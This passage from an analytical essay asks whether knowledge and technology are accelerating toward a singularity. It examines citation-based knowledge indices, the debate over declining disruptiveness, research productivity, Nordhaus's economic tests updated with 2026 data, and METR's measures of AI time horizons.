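−(V_α / dW) log₂(V_α / dV_β)

W is the number of citations in the network and d is the number of works that α cites. V_α counts the citations to α and to all its descendants, split among the ancestors when a descendant has several. A paper scores highly if much of the later literature descends from it and if the works it cites have even more descendants.

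Suppose papers B and C cite A, and D cites B. There are three citations, so W and V_A are both 3, while V_B is 1. B contributes ⅓ × log₂3, or 0.53 bits, and the other papers contribute nothing. Whatever its content, a fifth paper raises the total to 1 bit if it cites C, but lowers it slightly, to 0.5 bits, if it cites B instead.

Three famous works top Wang and colleagues' ranking by this index: a laboratory manual on molecular cloning, an atlas of protein sequences, and the 1948 paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory. The database lists no references for any of them, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of groundbreaking work. But Shannon credits earlier work by Nyquist and Hartley in his opening paragraph, so in his case the database is missing references.

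### The straight line and its bends

Kang and colleagues calculated the index for each year from 1920 for publications and from 1990 for patents, because earlier citations were too sparse. They fitted only a straight line and an exponential to the first 70% of each series, then used both to forecast the remaining 30%, about thirty years for publications. The straight line did better for both publications and patents by the usual measures of fit.

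Knowledge grows less linearly in individual fields. Kang and colleagues fitted connected line segments to the growth of 19 disciplines and 292 subfields, and the slope changes at least once in most of them. It changes around 1949, 1963 and 1977 in mathematics. In molecular biology it changes around 1955, two years after the discovery of DNA's double helix, and again around 1981. The number of publications does not change unusually at these points, but changes in slope are more common just after a field produces a paper that breaks sharply with earlier work. Kang and colleagues think belief in a knowledge explosion is widespread because people notice the change of pace after a breakthrough and mistake it for the general trend.

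The match with breakthroughs is weaker support than it seems, because Kang and colleagues identify breakthroughs from citation patterns in the same network. Some important changes also don't appear as bends. Neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning has a bend after 1978, although deep learning transformed both in the 2010s. And if the slope usually gets steeper at a bend, as their explanation of the supposed explosion suggests, the straight segments roughly approximate an accelerating curve.

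### Whether the line comes from the measure

In the simplest version of the index, where each paper descends from only one earlier work, the total cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of citations. Each doubling of the literature raises this limit by one bit, so if the literature grows exponentially, the limit rises linearly.

Kang and colleagues use the version in which papers have several parents. The ceiling does not strictly hold there, because the algorithm cuts papers into ever smaller fragments, but the same difficulty remains. Suppose each generation has twice as many papers as the last, and every paper cites eight papers from the previous generation, with citations spread equally across that generation. Once this network is large, the formula adds four bits per generation, one for the doubling and three for the eight references. The index therefore rises linearly for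 as long as the literature grows exponentially, regardless of what the papers contain.

Real networks are messier than this, so the straight line was not guaranteed. But you would expect one from an exponentially growing literature with unchanging citation habits, whether knowledge was growing explosively or not at all, so the finding is not evidence for either.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), points to a similar problem. It uses a standard model of citation networks, in which papers with many citations attract more, to derive that the index grows roughly as the (m+1)th root of the network's size, where m is the average number of references per paper. With m around 10, doubling the network raises the index by only about 6.5%. If the literature grows by 5% a year, the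 index takes over 150 years to double. That growth is still exponential, but over a century it stays within 3% of a straight line.

The 2024 study has been available as a preprint since July 2023, at first under the title *Knowledge does not explode but increases linearly over time*, and does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Little criticism of it has been published. The network scientist Xiangyi Meng told Physics World (*Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study*, 2024) that the linear result was "surprising" and "somewhat pessimistic". He thought growth slightly faster than linear was more likely, given how much civilisation has accelerated over longer timescales.

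### The age of proved conjectures

Kang and colleagues also offer a test that does not use the index. They listed 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and calculated how old each was when it was proved. The ages ranged from 2 to 387 years, with an average of about 55 and a median of 33. They found no significant trend in the average age for each year, and took this as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace.

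However, the average age can stay constant under almost any pattern of growth. Suppose the number of conjectures mathematicians pose doubles every 20 years, and each one takes 33 years to prove. The number of proofs then also grows exponentially, doubling every 20 years, while the average age stays constant.

The average can even rise when discovery speeds up. Suppose mathematicians pose ten conjectures a year. They prove nine of each year's ten after ten years, but the tenth is too hard. After a century there are a hundred hard conjectures, about 50 years old on average. Then a machine proves all of them in one year. That year's total is 109 proofs instead of nine, and the average age of the conjectures proved rises from 10 years to about 46.

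In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 35-year-old problem about waves. The Riemann hypothesis, which dated from 1859, was proved in November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The average age of these two problems is 101 years. Adding them to Kang and colleagues' list would give evidence of a slowdown, even though AI solved hundreds of open problems that year.

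The list also leaves out conjectures that are still open, so it includes a recent conjecture only if someone proved it quickly. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to account for open conjectures. Their data were consistent with a constant 1% chance of a proof each year, or an average wait of 100 years. But they thought the record was too short and unsteady for firm conclusions, partly because growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern.

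### Disruptive papers and patents

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who is also one of Kang's co-authors, reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive". A disruptive work makes its predecessors seem irrelevant, so later authors cite it without citing the works it built on. A consolidating work adds to its predecessors, and later authors cite both. The formula, known as the CD index, is

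CD = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only its references. If these are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 4/10, or 0.4. The scale runs from −1, fully consolidating, to 1, fully disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk scored how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were, based on the citations they received in their first five years. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, though, so their share shrank as the literature grew. If each of these works added one unit to the stock of knowledge, the stock would have grown linearly.

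Vincent Holst and colleagues in Brussels blamed the decline on missing data in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). If a database loses the reference list of the paper in the example above, no other paper can appear to cite those references. Both nⱼ and nₖ then become zero, all eight papers that cite the paper count towards nᵢ, and its score rises from 0.4 to 1. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1, which a fault in the plotting software had left off the original charts. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, they checked 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

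Such errors were more common in older records, so the measured average can fall even when the true average does not change. If the true average is always 0.05, but 20% of early papers and 1% of recent ones have lost their references, the measured average falls from 0.24 to 0.06.

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026 with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk, who reran the analysis with the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model and still found a significant decline. The decline was as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. They also objected that one in five works in the critics' data was not research, including editorials, obituaries and children's books, which cite nothing.

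Both sides are probably partly right. Holst and colleagues changed their title from "hidden drivers" to "can partially drive" for the published version, although Vrije Universiteit Brussel still says almost the entire decline disappears after correction. On the other side, even a small decline can be statistically significant in a sample as large as the 22 million papers in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the reply. The comparison with Nobel laureates is more informative, but it doesn't support the original figure of over 90%. Kang and colleagues, including Funk, calculated the index only for papers with at least one recorded reference, as the critics recommend.

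The original study used Web of Science, a commercial database, so outsiders cannot easily repeat it. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, see the dispute as an argument for more open research methods.

A second objection is that reference lists have grown longer, which would lower scores even if the data were perfect. A paper with forty references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with ten, so it scores lower even if its ideas are just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) adjusted for such changes and found no real trend between 1995 and 2015. Park and colleagues answer that the steepest decline came before 1990. For patents, Macher and colleagues argued in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) that the original data omitted many citations. After correcting for this, they found that highly disruptive patents became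 more common after 2008, especially in information technology.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest defense of the claim that disruptiveness has declined. It inventories 105 studies, most of which report a decline, and Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors. Many of the studies apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so they provide far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. The more persuasive studies don't use citation data. They find, for example, that new firms displace old ones less often than before and that new car models differ less from earlier ones. Even so, the total amount of new knowledge can still be rising while the average work becomes less disruptive.

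### The rising cost of each advance

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues asked how much research it takes to keep a technology improving, rather than using citations. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a useful quantity divided by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

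Their best-known case is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an early version of their paper.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere. Research on corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster than before. For new drugs, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while research productivity fell to about a fifth of its starting level. As cancer deaths fell, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial dropped from more than eight in 1985 to just over one by 2006. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years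 since the 1930s.

The blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues take steady progress as given and calculate how much research effort it requires, so these figures do not show that progress has stopped. Chip density grew exponentially throughout, so the figures are compatible with knowledge growing much faster than Kang's straight line.

The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Over those 43 years, density rose about three-million-fold and the number of researchers only 18-fold, so each researcher added over a hundred thousand times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971. By that measure, ideas became far easier to find. Economists have good reason to prefer percentages, because a doubling of computing power matters more to users than a fixed number of extra transistors.

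Some of the measured research may also serve other goals. Chip companies work on power consumption as well as density, and seed companies work on pest resistance, so comparing all their research with only one kind of improvement understates what it achieves. Similarly, if 18 times as many researchers do only about four times as much useful work because they duplicate one another's efforts, ideas have become about four times harder to find, rather than 18 times.

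Whether falling research productivity would prevent a singularity depends on how fast the difficulty of research grows compared with the research workforce. The number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If AI could do the research, and each doubling let the same spending on chips run twice as many AI researchers, the workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't prove that automated research would slow down.

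### Finding breakthroughs in the words of patents

Comparing patents by their text helps with older ones, because patents did not routinely list references until 1947. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of about nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They reasoned that a breakthrough should differ from earlier patents, because it is new, and resemble later ones, because other inventors build on it. They scored each patent by dividing its similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones.

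One study classed the top 10% of patents as breakthroughs and counted them per person. The counts came in three waves, in the later nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the years after 1980, when computing and communications dominated. This doesn't look like a steady acceleration or a steady decline.

The index can show when exceptional patents cluster, but not whether the average patent has become better or worse over the long term. Language changes over 170 years, so Kelly and colleagues adjusted each patent's score for the average of its year. This removes false trends caused by changes in wording, but also any real rise or fall in average quality.

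Bowen and colleagues also analyze patent text, but they look at the average patent. They measure how quickly the words in a patent are spreading through other patents at the time. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, this measure of "disruptive potential" peaked around 1950 and had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Both results can be true. If 100 patents out of 1,000 are breakthroughs in one year and 200 out of 10,000 in a later year, the number has doubled while the share has fallen from 10% to 2%.

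### Whether AI changes these measures

AI research is one of the inventory's exceptions to declining disruptiveness. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another found the same for economics papers about machine learning after 2010. However, Cao and Cai (2026) found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020 in nearly every branch of the technology. All three studies concern research about AI or its methods, and their data end too early to show how today's AI systems affect research in general.

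In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Hao and colleagues studied the use of AI in about 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered an almost 5% narrower range of topics, apparently because scientists used AI where data were already plentiful. Scientists who were already more productive may have been more likely to adopt AI, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference in output and citations. Most of the period studied was also before AI systems could carry out research by themselves.

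The CD index uses five years of later citations, so nobody can calculate it for papers published in 2026 until 2031. Text-based scores for patents require a similar wait. AI may change how people cite. If authors use it to compile longer reference lists, disruption scores will fall even if the ideas are as original as before.

Some results may not enter the data at all. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) notes that the mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis released the proof as 17 million lines of code instead of a traditional paper. The code has no reference list, so a citation index can register the proof only through papers other people write about it.

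## Economic tests for an approaching singularity

Citations and wording can show that an idea is new, but not that anyone has used it. Economic output is a better measure of use, because knowledge that lets people produce more with the same labour and capital should eventually raise output. The economist William Nordhaus based a definition of the singularity on output and listed the signs that should appear in national statistics as the singularity approached.

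### Nordhaus's definition

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a boundary that rapid progress in information technology and AI might cross, after which improvements in computing would cascade through the economy and sharply raise economic growth. He sets the threshold at 20% growth a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses a higher threshold, 30% a year for the world economy. Nordhaus's 2017 paper revised a 2015 draft, and the journal version (Nordhaus, 2021) has the same title.

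Whether better computers make an economy grow faster depends on how well information can replace other goods and inputs. Nordhaus points out that phones can't produce the food consumers need, and that production also takes labour, energy and materials.

Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more of it per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever has become cheaper. When it is below 1, they spend a smaller share on it, even though they use more of it.

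### Substitution between goods

Suppose people buy only two goods, which Nordhaus calls information and handicrafts, and spend half their money on each. Productivity rises by 10% a year in information and 1% a year in handicrafts. Total consumption grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 5.5% a year. Prices fall as productivity rises, and after about 32 years the price of information relative to handicrafts is a sixteenth of what it was.

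| Relative price of information | Share of spending on information, elasticity 0.5 | Growth | Share of spending on information, elasticity 1.5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 1/16, after 32 years | 20% | 2.8% | 80% | 8.2% |
| 1/256, after 65 years | 6% | 1.5% | 94% | 9.5% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first sixteenfold fall in the price of information leads people to buy only four times as much of it relative to handicrafts, so information's share of spending shrinks. Growth falls towards 1%, the rate at which handicrafts improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied industries such as the performing arts where productivity hardly rises.

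With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 64 times as much information relative to handicrafts, and growth climbs towards a limit of 10%. Nordhaus therefore concludes that consumer demand can speed up growth but can't produce a singularity.

He tested this on 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest generally lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information categories, including internet services and telecommunications, gained share as their prices fell, but he found no consistent sign of elastic demand among them. Rising incomes could also explain the gain. The test assumes that prices change because technology does, which is more plausible for computers than for hospital care.

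### Substitution between computers and workers

Nordhaus's route to a singularity runs through production. In his model, companies use labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. The quality of the capital improves every year, and "effective capital" is its amount multiplied by its quality. Then

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

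where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy, α also equals capital's share of national income.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, workers become the bottleneck as capital improves, so α and growth in output per person both fall towards zero. For example, if every delivery van needs a driver, better navigation software eventually stops adding deliveries. If the elasticity is exactly 1, α stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate.

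If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 and labour stops limiting production. Suppose labour no longer limits production, the quality of capital improves by 10% a year, and saving adds 5% a year to the capital stock. Output then grows by about 15% a year. After seven years quality has doubled, so each unit of capital produces twice as much, and saving the same fraction of output adds 10% a year to the stock. Output growth rises to about 20% a year, then to about 30% after another seven years and about 50% seven years after that.

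The growth rate eventually grows exponentially, so output is doubly exponential and the model has no finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type I growth explosion.

He ran a simulation with constant labour, quality improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wages also rose, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero.

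The timing is very sensitive to the elasticity. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Suppose the share starts at 40% and effective capital per worker grows 13% a year. The share then reaches 80% after 73 years if the elasticity is 1.25, 44 years if it is 1.5, and 29 years if it is 2. The 10% improvement in quality is also an assumption, and AI systems that did research could raise it.

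### The tests and their first results

Nordhaus looked for signs of this process in US data. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the six tests in the 2015 version. He later replaced two of them, the price of capital goods and the growth of wages, with the elasticity of substitution and a check for productivity gains that official statistics miss.

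| Test | Version | Sign of a singularity | What US data showed | Verdict | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Both | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income | Both | Rises towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital relative to output | Both | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative | None |
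| Information capital's share of all capital | Both | Rises towards 100% | Rose slowly | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Price of capital goods | 2015 | Falls fast | Fell slowly, except for computers | Negative | None |
| Wage growth | 2015 | Speeds up | Slowed down | Negative | None |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | 2021 | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
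| Unmeasured productivity gains | 2021 | Productivity speeds up outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative | None |

The elasticity of substitution deserves the most weight among these tests because it determines whether growth in the model explodes, fades or settles down. Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish it from 1. He did find signs that information capital replaces other inputs with an elasticity above 1, though the elasticity for equipment may have been lower since 2000.

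Rising productivity growth is the most important prediction, but it could have many causes. Capital's share is also hard to interpret. Nordhaus counts all income other than pay as capital's share, including depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. Some economists attribute much of the share's rise to housing or measurement errors. Both projected dates assume that slow trends continue in a straight line, so they would be wrong if AI changed those trends.

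One participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus relied on fairly little data from a short period and on strong assumptions about how technology affects growth. Roodman's fit covered thousands of years of output but did little to explain the mechanism behind growth.

### The scoreboard in late 2026

The closest thing to a published update is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which rates twelve series. As of 1 July 2026, it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Overall, it found "no decisive evidence".

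The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulates how far the series might drift by chance if it had stayed at its 2010 trend level. A value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% as mild. Six of the twelve series reached at least "mild", compared with the two or three expected if nothing had changed. But many of the series move together, and a trend that began long before modern AI can score as strong just by continuing. Both of the strong series, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are trends of this kind.

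**Productivity growth** still shows no sign of an approaching singularity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) put total factor productivity growth at 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024, and the bureau's *Productivity* page now gives 0.9% for 2025. Growth averaged 1.0% a year in 2019–25, above the 0.6% of 2007–19 but below the 1.3% of 2000–07.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour worked grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest for six years. Over the year to that quarter, it grew by 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947, so productivity growth has recovered from a slump to about its post-war average. The largest year-on-year rise in output per hour in the release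 is 5.0%, at corporations outside finance. Output per hour in manufacturing fell slightly.

The test based on **capital's share** is still positive. Workers received 52.7% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a Commerce Department figure for the whole economy and says 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. If everything else counts as capital income, as Nordhaus assumed, capital's share of nonfarm business output is 47.3%. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2096, so the projected date has hardly changed.

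The **wage growth** test from the 2015 list still fails. Hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year after inflation. In Nordhaus's model, pay growth equals productivity growth divided by the elasticity. With productivity up 2.4% and an elasticity of 1.25, pay should have risen about 1.9%. One year is weak evidence, but the gap suggests that something besides his mechanism is reducing workers' share of income. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7% over the same year, which could reflect automation, higher prices or both.

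The **information capital** test remains positive, though less dramatically than news about data centres might suggest. The Stanford lab finds that information equipment's share of business equipment has returned to its level of the early 2000s. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, investment in software grew by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than any other kind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' detailed figures also end in 2024, so they miss most of the latest building boom.

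The **capital relative to output** test would still be negative, because output grew about 0.1% a year faster than capital from 2019 to 2025. The Stanford lab has dropped this test because an economy run by machines would eventually get more output from each unit of capital, which would push the ratio down. Even in Nordhaus's own equations, the ratio eventually levels off, because he measures capital in effective units and output becomes proportional to effective capital once labour stops mattering.

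The other results are unknown. The Stanford lab left out the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also left out unmeasured productivity because no regular source exists, but hopes to add it through GDP-B, its project on gains that standard accounts omit. Nobody seems to have updated Nordhaus's tests of consumer spending or capital-goods prices.

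### What output misses

Official statistics count what people pay for. Suppose a shop owner pays a translator $200 a year and then switches to a free AI system. If she spends the $200 on something else, measured output stays the same, although she now has both the translation and the other purchase. If she works less instead, measured output falls.

Improvements in product quality cause a similar problem. Statisticians try to adjust for them, but Nordhaus accepts that statisticians underestimate growth in several industries, and calls mobile phones a clear example. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that statistics were missing an explosion of productivity from Silicon Valley.

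The first of Nordhaus's two answers is that unmeasured improvements in things businesses buy should still appear in the productivity of those businesses. If a carmaker's design software gets better and statisticians don't notice, the carmaker will seem to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus looked for such gains outside information technology and found no broad acceleration up to 2014. This is a good test for business software, but it can't detect benefits that go straight to consumers, such as a free translation.

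His second answer is that information is only a small part of what people have to buy, so even large errors in that part change total spending only slightly. As with counts of papers, an error could conceal a singularity only if it kept growing, because a constant error can't hide acceleration.

New technology can also take years to affect output. Companies first have to retrain staff and reorganise work, and statistics count much of that effort as a cost. Productivity may therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February that the gains had begun. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was moving from experimentation to "structural utility", and that a small group of "power users" was automating whole workflows. Five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in productivity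 growth, which is consistent with his claim because productivity can revive without growing explosively.

How much people use AI also limits the possible gain. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from *The Economist*, puts the share of US work hours involving generative AI at 4.1% in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. If workers got a third more done in those hours, total output per hour would be about 2% higher. That would be a one-time gain, spread over the years people took to adopt the technology. The figures predate this year's AI agents, though, and an agent that works alone may not use any human hours.

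Investment booms distort output figures in the opposite direction. If a company builds a data centre for $1 billion with domestic labour and materials, output rises by $1 billion at once, even if nobody ever uses the building. The effect is smaller when the chips come from abroad, because statisticians subtract imports. Extra capital can also raise output per worker without improving total factor productivity, which slowed in 2025 despite the software boom.

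Such a boom can even make the capital-share test look positive. Suppose a company earns $100 million from its chips after paying its staff, while the chips lose $80 million of their value. The gross figures count all $100 million as capital income, but the owners are only $20 million better off. A shift from long-lasting buildings to chips that quickly become obsolete can therefore raise capital's measured share of income without making its owners richer.

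### Whether economic data would come too late

Even if correct, these results may offer little reassurance to someone worried about a rapid intelligence explosion. AI systems might transform research inside a few companies long before most businesses changed how they worked. Economic growth would then remain ordinary until shortly before the singularity, or even until after AI systems had become far more capable than people.

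Past elasticities may also be a poor guide to the effects of such machines. Nordhaus notes that cutting the number of pilots on a plane from two to one doubles labour productivity, but cutting it from one to none makes it infinite. Decades of data on the first change would be of very little use in predicting the effect of the second. He also describes the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for being able to add several columns of figures at once, until adding machines made the skill worthless. Computers can replace one job completely while the average elasticity across the economy stays near 1.

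Noise in the data adds to the delay. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows total factor productivity growing by 3.9% in 2021, shrinking by 1.1% in 2022 and growing by 1.6% in 2023. If annual growth kept varying as much as it did from 2021 to 2025, you would need about 13 years of data to be reasonably sure that its average had risen from 1% to 2%. The pandemic exaggerated those swings, but detecting a change of that size would take years even in a calmer period. Early estimates are also revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew by 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.9% a month later.

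A small acceleration would take a long time to show up in economic data, but growth of 20% a year would be obvious almost immediately. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a claim that the economic singularity has already happened.

Financial decisions could provide an earlier warning, because investors act on what they expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand higher interest rates. The Stanford lab rates current real (after-inflation) interest rates as mild evidence. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter infer expectations from spending. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. Spending that much would risk bankruptcy if profits didn't grow to match. In their model, it makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity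 in the AI sector by about 2.7.

That is evidence of what the companies expect, and they may be wrong. A 2.7-fold gain in one sector is also much less than a singularity in the whole economy, particularly if other goods and services are hard to replace.

The forum participants drew a moderate conclusion from Nordhaus's tests. One counted them as evidence against an early singularity and thought that, on economic arguments alone, a singularity by 2100 was probably less than 50% likely, but still saw "a meaningful probability soon". This reading seems fair because the tests mostly extend old trends.

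### Whether knowledge without economic effects should count

In Nordhaus's view, growth in any technology has to be weighted by how much people value its products, so he would reject treating output as only a delayed measure of technological progress. Computing has become millions of billions of times faster and cheaper than the best human calculators of the nineteenth century, yet US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s, which is very different from what anyone who equated progress in computing with progress in general would have expected.

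This argument is strong against definitions based on a transformation of human life. If people still work the same hours in the same jobs and buy much the same things after a new technology arrives, it is hard to say that life can no longer continue in its familiar form. Kurzweil himself calls the slowdown in measured productivity growth one of "the great economic mysteries of the past decade" in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation.

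Weighting by market value leaves out some very important changes. A proof of a famous theorem may earn nothing for decades, and the unused machine in the locked-room case would never earn anything. Output is also a poor measure of danger. Nordhaus looks at autonomous weapons and finds that pay had risen slightly as a share of US defence spending over two decades, so spending had not yet shifted from soldiers to machines. But a new weapon could change who holds power, or destroy much of what people have built, without first making the economy grow.

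## Measuring acceleration in AI capability and AI research

An intelligence explosion could be well under way before it affected economic output. Detecting it earlier requires measuring how capable AI models are and how much they speed up the research that produces their successors. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measure of capability, which it expresses in hours of human work.

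### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs. The model usually finishes several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for the first version, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and described it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the easiest tasks, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes people three seconds. One of the hardest, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The researchers paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and a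 program scored the results.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the next step is to fit an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. The chance of success is therefore 50% when t equals h, the time horizon. A typical model with a horizon of two hours might succeed at 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate would be about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

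A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still consistently succeed at some of them and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

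The people METR timed were also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour horizon may equal only 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. The difference matters for predicting which jobs AI can do, but it doesn't affect the doubling time if the same factor applies to short and long tasks.

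### Whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the 2019–25 data, but the exponential fitted much better than either.

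However, o3 was already above the trend. In January 2026, METR revised its task set and expanded it to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times from the old and new task sets.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original results for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
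| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. In both columns, the doubling time gets shorter as you drop the older models. Super-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single change around 2024 from one exponential to a faster one. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. The doubling time for models from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131 after METR revised the tasks, although random noise, new testing software and a slightly different set of models may also have contributed.

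Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose steadily with task length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

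Models were crossing this easy stretch just when growth seemed to speed up. The horizon rose from five or six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling time of less than three months. Growth beyond the easy stretch was somewhat slower. The horizon rose from two hours on the revised tasks for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling time of a little under four months. That is still much shorter than the original seven months, so the speed-up was probably real, but the doubling time doesn't seem to have kept shrinking since.

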